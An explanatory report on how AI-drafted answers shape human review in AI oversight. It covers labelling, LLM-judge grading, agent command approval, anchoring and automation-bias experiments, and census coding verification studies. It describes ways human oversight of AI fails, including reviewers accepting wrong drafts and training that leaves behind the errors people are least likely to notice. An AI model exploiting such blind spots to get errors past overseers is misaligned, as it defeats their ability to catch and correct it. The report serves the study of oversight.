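# How machine-drafted answers affect human review in AI oversight

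## What is a machine draft in a review process, and how is the review judged?

A machine draft is an answer that an AI system has produced before a person starts work on the same item. In much of AI oversight, the person's job is then to approve or correct that answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple case. A reviewer sees a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report, below a sentence that gives one figure "according to the AI" and a question about whether that figure is correct. One of these tables lists Scope 3 emissions (indirect emissions along a company's value chain) as 869 tonnes for 2019 and 533 for 2020. Suppose the AI gives 869 as the 2020 figure, which is the right row but the wrong column. The reviewer can click "Correct", or click "Incorrect" and type in 533.

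The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand to imitate a language model's mistakes, and they planted four kinds of error, including a wrong reporting year. The reviewer has everything needed to catch this error. It is less obvious whether the reviewer will catch it, and whether someone looking for the 2020 figure with only the table and no suggestion would have made the same mistake.

### Where reviewers meet machine drafts

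The emissions screen is an example of pre-annotation, a common way of labelling training data. A model proposes labels for a large batch of documents or images, and annotators check them and correct the errors. Other models are then trained on the labels, so a mistake that annotators let through can carry over into the next generation of systems, as Beck and colleagues point out.

Grading model answers works in a similar way. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing chatbots, developed at Singapore's government technology agency. A language model acting as judge first suggests labels for the chatbot's responses and highlights claims in them, and human reviewers see both. The suggested labels are the draft, and the chatbot's responses are the material under review. The human reviewers' labels then determine which automated judges may score the remaining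 responses. A reviewer who accepts a wrong label therefore raises the measured reliability of any judge that makes the same mistake.

Reviewers also approve the work of agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user may have to approve single commands, or a whole plan before the work begins. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 2026 a classifier would replace these approval prompts by default on several subscription plans, and that manual approval would return if the agent got stuck after repeated blocks. Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves when an agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

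AI-generated code also needs approval, and there is a lot of it. Google's chief executive said AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite shares at least as high for Anthropic and OpenAI. They also quote the definition behind Anthropic's figures for work that its model "leads", in which the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They object that a person can do all of this without understanding the output.

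AI-written reports are probably the hardest drafts to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which AI agents do safety research and increasingly write the overall assessment of whether the next model is safe to deploy. People would judge these assessments without a reference answer to check them against, and experts may disagree about what a good answer is.

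These settings differ in whether reviewers can work without the draft. A labelling team can hide the model's suggestion and give annotators only the raw document. When an agent writes code, the draft is the product under review, so a team can change only what reviewers do before they read it.

### Why reviewers get a draft at all

People usually use machine drafts in review to save time and money. Beck and colleagues describe annotation work that used to take weeks and now takes days. AI systems also add to the pressure by producing more material that needs review. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes this point using Google's code as an example.

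The other reason is that some tasks are beyond a reviewer working alone. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented the problem as a shortage of human attention. Its example was a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a phone that somebody may have lost. People could settle each case, but the robot cannot ask them every time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) moved the emphasis to people's ability to give reliable labels, reward signals or critiques to a system that may be better than they are at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin and colleagues think the shortage of attention will become a problem first, because the volume of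 output could overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does.

Proposed methods include plain conversation with the model, written critiques by a second model, and debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a human judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the leading protocol. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that in some important real settings the judge will plausibly see the output before or during the evaluation. A method that works for a judge with no prior opinion may not work for a judge who has seen the output.

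### Three ways to arrange the review

In **draft-first review**, the reviewer sees a proposed answer and decides whether to keep or change it. The emissions screen and Kaleidoscope both work this way, although Kaleidoscope's reviewers must pick a label from the full list instead of clicking "approve". Statistical offices had clerks check each other's work this way long before language models, and they call it dependent verification because the checker can see the first clerk's code. The weakness, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), is that the person decides after seeing the machine's output and so has to tell good advice from bad.

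In **own-answer-first review**, the reviewer records an answer before seeing the draft and may then revise it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a version for accountants, who write down a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 percent before the screen shows the AI's output. Psychologists have long used this sequence in experiments, where it is called the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that the gap between the initial and final answers measures how much a person relied on the advice. The accounting proposal leaves open whether the procedure reduces harmful reliance on the AI or merely makes accountants more committed to mistakes they have already made.

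In **independent review**, the second person works from the source without seeing the first answer, and someone then compares the two answers. When two people separately type in the same records, this is called double keying. If the answers differ, another person settles the case, which is called arbitration. One of the two readers can be a machine. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo labeled sentences before anyone considered the model's output, and a senior expert then ruled on selected disagreements. Independent review requires two readers to do the same work, and the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both of them make.

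The EU's AI Act has a rule for remote biometric identification, meaning systems that recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. In this report's terms, this is draft-first review done twice rather than independent review, because both people start from the match the system proposed, even if they work independently of each other.

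### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

Three biases come up whenever people discuss why a reviewer might let the 869 stand.

Anchoring is the influence of a value or answer seen first on a later judgement. The value can come from any source, including a colleague or a roll of the dice.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output because it came from a machine, and to give too little weight to evidence against it. The European Commission's text of Article 14 names this bias and requires that human overseers be able to stay aware of it.

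Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. That belief may come from a machine or from the reviewer's own first answer. The bias affects where the reviewer looks, so someone who half believes the draft searches the table for 869, finds it, and stops before reading the column heading.

All of these can end in the same click on "Correct", so a missed error does not reveal its cause. To separate them, a researcher has to change something about the situation. If reviewers accept 869 just as often when they think a clerk supplied it, automation bias is a poor explanation. Own-answer-first review keeps the machine's figure away from the reviewer's first judgement, but leaves plenty of room for confirmation bias in favour of that judgement. (Why a first answer has these effects at all is a matter for the psychology of attention and effort.)

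### From detection rate to outgoing error rate

To judge a review, one needs to know how good the drafts were and what the reviewer did to them:

- The **draft error rate**, *e*, is the share of drafts that are wrong before review.
- The **detection rate**, *d*, is the share of the errors in the drafts that the reviewer notices and corrects.
- The **false correction rate**, *f*, is the share of right drafts that the reviewer turns into wrong answers.

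Take a batch of *N* drafts. Of these, *eN* are wrong. The reviewer repairs a share *d* of them, which leaves *e*(1 − *d*)*N* errors. The other (1 − *e*)*N* drafts were right, and the reviewer spoils a share *f* of those, which adds (1 − *e*)*fN* errors. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the **outgoing error rate**, the share of answers that are still wrong after review:

outgoing error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

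Beck and colleagues measure an "undercorrection" rate, which corresponds to 1 − *d*, and an "overcorrection" rate, which corresponds to *f*. But they count an error as caught once the reviewer flags it, whereas under the formula above, a reviewer who flags 869 and then enters another wrong number has not detected the error.

In an invented example, a model drafts 1,000 labels and gets 100 wrong, so *e* is 10%. Reviewers correct 60 of the 100 errors (*d* = 60%) and change 18 of the 900 correct labels to wrong ones (*f* = 2%). That leaves 40 + 18 = 58 wrong labels, an outgoing error rate of 5.8%. When the same people label the same 1,000 items without a draft, they get 25 wrong among the 100 items the model got wrong and 72 wrong among the other 900.

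| | Wrong among the 100 items the model got wrong | Wrong among the 900 items the model got right | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with no review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Person without a draft | 25 | 72 | 97 |
| Person correcting the draft | 40 | 18 | 58 |

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

A draft can make reviewers miss more of the model's errors and still improve the finished work. In this example, people working alone gave 75 right answers on the 100 items where the model failed, while people who saw the draft gave only 60. But total errors fell from 97 to 58, because the draft saved people from many mistakes of their own on the other 900 items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) scores human accuracy separately on the items the model got wrong and those it got right, because assistance can raise overall accuracy while lowering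 it on the items that need correction.

The answer to the second question also depends heavily on the quality of the drafts. If the model gets 400 of the 1,000 labels wrong and every other rate in the example stays the same, reviewers let through 160 errors and add 12. That total of 172 is worse than the 148 errors people make without a draft. The break-even point, beyond which it is better to start afresh, lies between the original example and this one. If the model gets only 10 labels wrong, reviewers fix 6 of them but spoil about 20 good ones, so the team would do better to use the drafts without review.

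In practice, the other rates will change as *e* changes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. If a better model halves *e* from 10% to 5% while *d* drops from 60% to 20%, the share of all answers with an undetected machine error stays at 4%, so the reviewed work is no better even though the model is.

The purpose of the review determines which of the two questions matters more. A team that labels training data mostly cares about the outgoing error rate. Someone who approves an agent's commands needs to catch the rare destructive one, and the outgoing error rate is nearly useless for measuring that. If one command in 1,000 is destructive and the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, three times as many destructive commands get through, but the outgoing error rate rises by only 0.04 percentage points.

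## Why does seeing an answer first change what a reviewer notices?

A reviewer who lets a destructive command through may have settled for something that looked plausible, stopped watching closely, or seen so few bad commands that they missed this one. Psychologists have mostly studied these causes one at a time, using general-knowledge questions, flight simulators and searches for hidden objects. The cause matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

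### Two explanations of anchoring

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who got 10 and 45 among those who got 65. The number plainly carried no information about the percentage, and paying participants for accuracy did not weaken its effect.

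People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. Both were far below the correct answer, 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. So a reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the draft still has an anchor, but it comes from their own work.

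Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor and move away from it only until they reach a value they find acceptable. Someone who would accept anything between 25 and 45 stops at 25 when starting from 10 and at 45 when starting from 65.

Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), pointed out that adjustment cannot fully explain anchoring, because anchors shift estimates even when they are already plausible. In an earlier experiment, suggested prices between $65,900 and $83,900 all pulled people's estimates for a house listed at $74,900, although none was far-fetched enough to need adjusting. Strack and Mussweiler proposed an alternative called selective accessibility. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a river of that length and recalls facts that fit, such as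 how far the United States stretches from north to south. Those facts are still fresh when the person estimates the river's actual length, so they pull the estimate toward 3,000 miles.

In one experiment, 32 students judged whether the Brandenburg Gate (or Cologne Cathedral) was larger or smaller than a given figure, then estimated either the same dimension or a different one. High and low figures moved estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when both questions concerned the same dimension, but only 0.24 apart when they concerned different ones. This difference is hard to explain as a simple pull towards a number, because a figure for the gate's height should then have affected estimates of its width just as much. With eight people in each group, though, the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

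Both explanations may be right. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, tracked the eyes of 97 people who estimated prices from customer reviews and quantities from pictures. With an anchor, people spent roughly a fifth less time looking at the relevant material. Part of that reduction may be because they had already compared the item with the anchor before estimating. In a second experiment, people took longer and adjusted their estimates more when the anchor was further from the true value, but still stopped short of it. Toilet paper, whose price people knew, was the one product in the first experiment that showed no significant anchoring.

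For review, selective accessibility is the more troubling of the two explanations. A good model's mistakes usually fall within the range a reviewer would accept, so the reviewer may have no reason to adjust.

### Checking replaces producing

Someone who has to supply the 2020 emissions figure must find the right row and column, while someone checking 869 can ask only whether it could be right, which is easier. Strack and Mussweiler's participants seem to have done the same with their anchors, testing whether the value could be true by looking for information that fit it. This strategy is often sensible, but it catches a wrong answer only if something about the answer doesn't fit, and a figure from the right table and row but the wrong column fits in most respects.

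Airline pilots can accept an answer on less evidence than they say they would need to reach it themselves. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The shutdowns are therefore hard to explain as deliberate caution, although stress could also have caused them.

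Asking reviewers whether they checked is not enough to establish that they did. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

### Reduced vigilance

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report on the work for NASA, describes how 80 students operated a basic flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

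The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. On six of them it gave no prompt, so a student who relied on it would miss the event, an error of omission. On the other six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and following that instruction was an error of commission.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
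| 6 events with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows from the other figures in its column.) Students with the aid missed 41% of the unprompted events, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Students with the aid still did better overall, as in the earlier invented labelling example, where the draft hid some of the model's errors but prevented more of the person's own.

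The students tended to make more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, and that following it made their responses more accurate. Overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain the errors, because the students guessed that it gave correct notice of about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats this as a problem of attention. The review found that operators become complacent when other manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Skitka's simulator fits this description, because the joystick needed constant attention and the aid gave students a reason to look at the gauges less. But the two groups performed about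 equally well on the joystick task, so any attention the students saved did not noticeably go into it.

Errors of commission are harder to explain by students looking elsewhere, because the aid's message points to what they need to check. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. People can also look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. These failures call for different fixes. Moving the evidence next to the draft might help a reviewer who never looked for it, but would do little for one who had read it and trusted the machine more.

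### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. According to the usual explanation, summarised in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people come to need stronger evidence before they report a target, and they give up sooner when they have not found one. False alarms fall along with hits. In review, rarer errors should therefore lower both the detection rate and the false correction rate.

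The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared, so a reviewer who is practised at catching figures from the wrong row could still be poor at catching a wrong unit that turns up twice a year.

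Suppose the same rates held for errors in drafts. If an error occurs in 1% of drafts and reviewers catch 92% of cases, it survives in 0.08% of the finished work. If a better model makes the error in only 0.15% of drafts but reviewers catch 27% of cases, it survives in 0.11%. The reviewed output is slightly worse even though the model makes the error almost seven times less often.

This example is probably extreme. The two rates come from different items, and the rarest ones may also have been less familiar or harder to see. Some misses in laboratory searches are hasty responses that people catch when they can correct their last answer. Findings from scanning pictures also may not apply to reading legal summaries. Still, the direction of the effect suggests that reviewers may miss a larger share of the errors as drafts improve.

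Rarity may also explain part of Skitka's result. Students without the aid had to spot all 100 events themselves, so they were in constant practice. Students with the aid had to find an event unprompted only six times in more than an hour. The experiment cannot separate the effect of having the aid from the effect of rarely having to find events unprompted.

### Mental load and the difficulty of checking

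Recchia and colleagues report that a 2017 evidence review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even when people had only a single task, although mental load made it worse. Jovchevski and colleagues give examples from the same review, including detecting cancer on scans and reading heart traces.

The effort of checking seems to affect whether reviewers accept errors mainly because they trust the machine too much or because they don't check carefully enough. In early experiments by Skitka and her colleagues, when all the relevant information was easy to reach, how strongly people believed computers were superior strongly predicted whether they followed a recommendation that other information contradicted. When the information took more work to get, that belief mattered much less, and attention and effort mattered more. So a reviewer who accepts a wrong figure printed beside the correct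 one may trust the machine too much, but one who accepts an unsupported claim in a 60-page report may just not have gone through the whole report.

### Deferring can be the rational choice

One could object to calling all this a bias, because following a source is a good policy if it is usually right and is right more often than the reviewer. A student in Skitka's experiment who always followed the aid would have got 88 of the 100 events right, more than the average student got without it. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some earlier successes in scalable oversight came from a similar policy, in which people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. A person and a model can do better together this way than either does alone, even if no one can tell when the model is wrong.

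Checking also has a price. If a draft is wrong with probability *e*, a check would expose and fix the error with probability *q*, and a missed error costs *L*, then the check is worth making when

*e* × *q* × *L* > cost of the check

If a command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destructive and would then do $10,000 of damage, a careful reading with an 80% chance of catching the problem saves $8 on average. That is worth a minute of an engineer's time but not an hour. At the same error rate, hardly any check is worth its cost for a training label whose error costs ten cents.

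Deferring to a machine becomes an error once contrary evidence is within reach. Jovchevski and colleagues include this condition in their definition of automation bias. Under that definition, a pilot who follows a wrong instruction with no sign that anything is amiss is not biased. They also exclude people whose workload leaves them no reasonable chance to check, because the fault then lies with whoever set the workload. A reviewer who has seen contrary evidence should judge the machine by how often it is right when that kind of evidence contradicts it, rather than by its overall record. In Skitka's experiment, the students knew that the instruments were always accurate, so they could have known that the machine was wrong whenever the instruments contradicted it.

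A second limit applies even when the reviewer is sensible to defer each time. An organisation that employs a reviewer to find the machine's errors gets nothing from one who accepts the machine's answer whenever in doubt, however good the resulting answers are.

### Tests of warnings, training, accountability and time

A general warning should help if people overrate the machine. Skitka's students all had one, and they followed most of the wrong instructions anyway.

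Her second experiment compared stronger measures, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another that they must. A third was taught about errors of omission and commission by name, and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. The training helped, but the third group still followed 43% of the instructions that the instruments contradicted. It did not reduce errors of omission, perhaps because there was no instruction to remind people of the lesson.

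Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither this reminder nor adding a second person had a measurable effect. The second person was also working through 75 multiplication problems, so the experiment is not a fair test of an undistracted colleague. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches will double the protection, since both people there also start from the machine's output.

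If reviewers miss errors because they aren't trying hard enough, making them accountable should help. When Mosier and colleagues did this with pilots, performance did not change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this was a post hoc finding, and conscientiousness may explain both their sense of accountability and their care. The nearest equivalent for anchoring is paying people for accuracy, which did not reduce the effect in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

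More time should help a reviewer who is overloaded or gives up too soon, but it is less likely to help one who spends it collecting support for the draft. When Recchia and colleagues had participants research a model's answers online, the participants became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

A more specific remedy, based on selective accessibility, is to make people look for reasons why the proposed answer is wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this on experts in a real-world setting and found that listing arguments against the anchor reduced its effect. Recchia and colleagues tried something similar with a language model, showing people its arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. Accuracy improved on the questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. The experiment also doesn't show which bias the arguments weakened. Everyone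 knew that the answers came from a model that was usually right, so people may have been deferring to a machine or just sticking with the first answer they saw.

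## What did census offices learn from checking clerks' work?

When statistical offices used draft-first review, checkers reviewed another clerk's draft, so trust in machines could not explain any mistakes they let stand. The offices also tried independent review and recorded what it cost.

### Turning a job description into a number

Census forms ask people to describe in their own words what work they do and what their employer makes or sells. Before an office can count the answers, a clerk has to give each one a number from a list of categories, which statisticians call coding. Lyberg (1986) reports in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* that coding the 1970 Swedish census took more than 300 person-years, and that the office hired around 300 temporary coders for each census.

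A code is correct if it matches what the person wrote, even if the person's answer was false. If a dentist writes "brain surgeon", the coder should enter the code for brain surgeons, say 411. Industry and occupation codes have several digits, and each further digit narrows the category. A coder who gets the last digit wrong may only confuse two kinds of factory, but an error in the first digit can record a factory worker as a miner.

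Coding mistakes are common. According to Lyberg, error rates between 10 and 20% are not unusual for occupation and industry, and in the 1970 Swedish census about 13.5% of the occupation codes were still wrong after checking. In some tests, coders who saw the same descriptions a second time gave more than 10% of them a different code.

Many of these errors cancel out in a table of national totals, because some miners are coded as stone-cutters and some stone-cutters as miners. They do more harm when someone needs the individual records. A researcher who selects the miners from a census file to study lung disease gets some people who never worked in a mine and misses the miners who were given other codes. The errors also distort comparisons over time. An early Swedish study of labour force data found that only 40% of the apparent moves between major occupation groups were real, and that coding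 errors had produced the rest.

### Dependent verification and the Swedish test of 1967

In dependent verification, a verifier reads the description along with the first coder's code, then keeps or replaces that code. The US Census Bureau added a supervisor to this process for its economic surveys. Cevis and Peregoy, in *An Overview of Quality Control Procedures in the Economic Area*, describe an inspector who checked whether each recorded industry code was correct. If there was a discrepancy or the case was ambiguous, the coding supervisor chose the right code and decided whom, if anyone, to charge with the error.

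Statistics Sweden had largely taken dependent verification for granted, and the planners of its 1965 census proposed no alternative. Then results from the US Census Bureau raised doubts about the method, and in 1967 the Swedish office tested its own checking. Three especially skilled coders each recoded a sample of census forms that verifiers had already checked, without seeing the others' work. Any code that at least two of them chose became the reference code. The researchers could then compare it with both the first coder's original code and the code that stood after the verifier had checked it.

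Lyberg gives detailed results for two items in one of the four subsamples:

| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in the code | 1 | 3 |
| Codes compared | 1,147 | 548 |
| Wrong before checking | 19 (1.7%) | 80 (14.6%) |
| Wrong after checking | 9 (0.8%) | 53 (9.7%) |
| Share of errors removed | 53% | 34% |

Checking worked least well where clerks had made the most errors. One likely reason is that a vague job description seems to fit several industry codes, so a wrong code doesn't stand out.

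The bottom row understates the detection rate if verifiers introduced any errors, because it subtracts those from the errors they corrected. For example, if they changed five correct industry codes to wrong ones, they must have corrected 32 others to reduce the errors from 80 to 53, and the detection rate would be 40%.

There is a bigger problem with the reference codes. The three skilled coders disagreed among themselves on 78 of 553 industry cases, or 14%, which is about as often as the ordinary coders were supposedly wrong. When two of the three outvoted the other, an ordinary coder who had sided with the loser got an error charged against them. Lyberg calls this dubious and thinks it probably makes dependent verification look worse than it was. But the objection has little force for the household item, where the skilled coders disagreed on only 5 of 1,152 cases and the verifiers still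 left 9 of 19 errors in place. (With so few errors, the 53% is itself only a rough figure.)

For everyday planning, Statistics Sweden often assumed that half of all wrong codes would survive dependent verification.

American offices found much the same. *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (Harris, 1984) describes the coding of medical records at the National Center for Health Statistics, the US agency that compiles figures on deaths and hospital stays. Several studies there and at the Census Bureau had found that dependent verifiers tended to favor the original coder's work, in some cases agreeing with as many as 70% of the wrong codes they saw. They almost never changed a right code to a wrong one.

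Dependent verification spoiled so few right codes that it could hardly make the work worse, but it could mislead the office about how accurate its coders were. If the 27 industry codes that the Swedish verifiers corrected were the only ones they changed, a manager relying on those changes would have estimated the coders' error rate at 5%, when it was nearly 15%. A manager can't tell from a low number of changes whether the coder is excellent or the verifier isn't checking much.

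### Errors planted in address lists

Address listing gave survey researchers a cleaner test, because it is easier to establish whether a house exists than which industry a job belongs to. Before interviewers can visit a random sample of homes, a field worker called a lister records every home in each chosen area. Often the lister starts with an existing address list, adds missing homes and deletes entries that don't belong, a method called dependent listing. A researcher can put errors in the list beforehand and see which ones the lister corrects.

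For *Confirmation Bias in Housing Unit Listing*, Eckman and Kreuter (2011) added false addresses to housing lists in Ann Arbor and Ypsilanti, Michigan, and removed real homes before listers checked the lists. The listers left 17% of the false addresses in place, and removing a real home made it 13.4 percentage points less likely to appear on the final list.

That was a small study in one corner of one state. *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and Their Effects on Survey Estimates* (Eckman, 2010), a dissertation that came out before the journal article, extended the experiment to 49 areas across the United States. Eckman took lists that earlier listers had made, removed 556 homes and added 421 entries, nearly all of them false. The 11 people who worked from the altered lists all had at least four years of interviewing experience. They restored only 64% of the removed homes, and each of them missed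 at least one.

Other listers covered the same areas without any list, so Eckman could also see how people do when they have nothing to correct. In the 46 areas where she could match all the versions, the two groups recorded these shares of the addresses:

| | Correcting a list | Starting without one |
|---|---|---|
| Homes left on the list | 96.1% | 86.7% |
| Homes removed from the list | 64.7% | 81.7% |
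| Entries added to the list | 25.1% | 6.6% |

People without a list found 82% of the homes Eckman had removed, a higher share than people with a list found. They couldn't have known which homes had been removed, so that figure is roughly how visible those homes were to someone walking past. Having a list seems to have kept the other group from recording some of them.

The list still helped overall. Eckman had removed about 6% of the homes from the lists, yet listers who had a list recorded 94% of all homes, against 86% for those who started without one. If the rates in the table held for any list, a list would help unless it left out more than a third of the homes. The comparison is imperfect because the listers who had a list were also better educated and more experienced. Some of the homes on the original lists could also have been mistakes that these listers copied, although interviewers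 who later visited a sample of those addresses rejected only about 1%.

The rates probably don't apply to every list. Removing a home from the list lowered its chance of being recorded by 27 percentage points in the areas with the most planted errors and by 19 points in the areas with the fewest, after allowing for how hard the removed homes were to find. Eckman had expected the opposite, that listers would stop trusting a list once they had found many errors in it. Eckman suggests that even the worst lists may not have been bad enough to arouse suspicion, or that listers judge a list's quality in some other way.

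This result is hard to reconcile with the laboratory finding that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, which would predict better detection on the worse lists. But the tasks differ, because someone searching an image for a weapon knows what to look for, while a lister has to notice that an address is absent from a page. The listers did worst when Eckman had removed an entire apartment building, although that might seem the easiest omission to spot.

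Some listers had sensible reasons for relying on the list. In interviews afterwards, they described locked buildings where they could not count the flats, and area boundaries they could not see on the ground. A few said that in such places they could only trust the list. They had no contrary evidence within reach, so it would be unfair to call this a bias. Training may also have played a part. Eckman had heard trainers tell listers, "When in doubt, list it", which would explain why they kept false addresses but not why they failed to add real ones.

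Managers can make the problem worse. One worker who updated addresses in New York for the 2010 census alleged in a blog post that supervisors told staff to accept the existing entry if they could not get into a building after two visits. A colleague had found more than 200 illegally divided rooms in a building where the official list showed fewer than 10. According to the same post, the crews who finished first got extra work, and some of those who finished last lost their jobs.

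The Census Bureau routinely checked listers' work by sending a senior colleague to the same area with the original list, and several published studies treated these checks as the standard of truth. Eckman points out that if the senior colleagues also tend to confirm what is on the list, those studies overestimated the lists' quality.

*Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) summarises experiments on both coding and listing. Verifiers of codes missed at least half of the errors. Listers added 81% of the missing homes, compared with 64% in Eckman's national study, so the size of the effect clearly varies between settings. The researchers still hoped to design dependent procedures that would avoid the problem, because independent verification costs more, is harder to run and introduces errors of its own.

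### Independent verification

Independent verification works only if the coders can't see each other's codes, and Lyberg describes several ways to hide them. Coders can write on the form if someone masks each code before passing the form on, but this is clumsy. An office can copy the forms, but this is expensive. Lyberg preferred to have coders write on separate sheets, so that a computer could match the codes afterwards.

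The office then needs a rule for choosing between the codes. In the three-way system, which the US Census Bureau used for its 1960 census, three people code each description selected for checking, and the office accepts the code that at least two of them chose. If all three differ, someone has to make a special decision.

The two-way system saves most of the third coder's work. Two people code the description, and if they agree, the office accepts their code, since a third coder could not change the majority. The third coder is needed only when the first two disagree. Both the American and the Swedish census offices used this system in 1970.

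Harris shows how this affects the workload, using a study of how coders classified causes of death. Harris and French (1980) had published that study four years earlier as *A methodological study of quality control procedures for mortality medical coding*. When two of three coders agree and one differs, any of the three may be the one who differs. In a third of these cases it is the person who would have coded last, so the first two agree and the office does not need the third.

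| Result with three coders | Share of records | Majority code right | Same records with two coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 90.3% | 98.5% | The two agree |
| Two agree | 8 to 9% | just under 80% | The two agree in a third of cases |
| None agree | about 1% | no majority | The two disagree |

Two coders agree on about 93% of records, so a third has to look at only the other 7%. The office needs about 2.07 codings per record instead of three. Harris estimated that accuracy would stay about the same, with roughly 97% of codes right, as long as the third coder's decisions were right about 80% of the time.

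Disagreement is a useful warning because the code was right 98.5% of the time when all three coders agreed, but only 80% of the time when they split two to one. In 1,000 records, about 85 would split this way, and around 17 of the majority codes would be wrong. An arbitrator who reviewed only disagreements could catch those errors, but would never see the 14 or so wrong codes among the 903 records on which everybody agreed.

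The two-way system hides a few more wrong codes. In a third of the split records, the two coders who agree happen to come first, so nobody consults the third coder, who would have disagreed. On Harris's figures, about 19 of the 31 wrong codes per 1,000 records would then pass as agreed codes.

An office can use these percentages to judge how far to trust agreement between coders. They do not show that independent verification corrects more errors than dependent verification, because the health statistics office did not use the two methods side by side. It also used independent coding mostly to measure quality. One coder handled a whole batch of records, and the others recoded only a sample to decide whether to accept the batch (acceptance sampling). The coders were already good, with error rates of around 3% in the early 1980s. Lyberg writes that independent verification is more reliable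 "almost by definition", which is reasonable, since a coder who can't see the first answer can't rely on it, but this is an argument rather than a measurement.

### When the majority is wrong

Harris names two conditions for majority rule to work. The coders should be about equally good, and each description should have only one right code. (In the mortality study, 98% of the medical descriptions did.)

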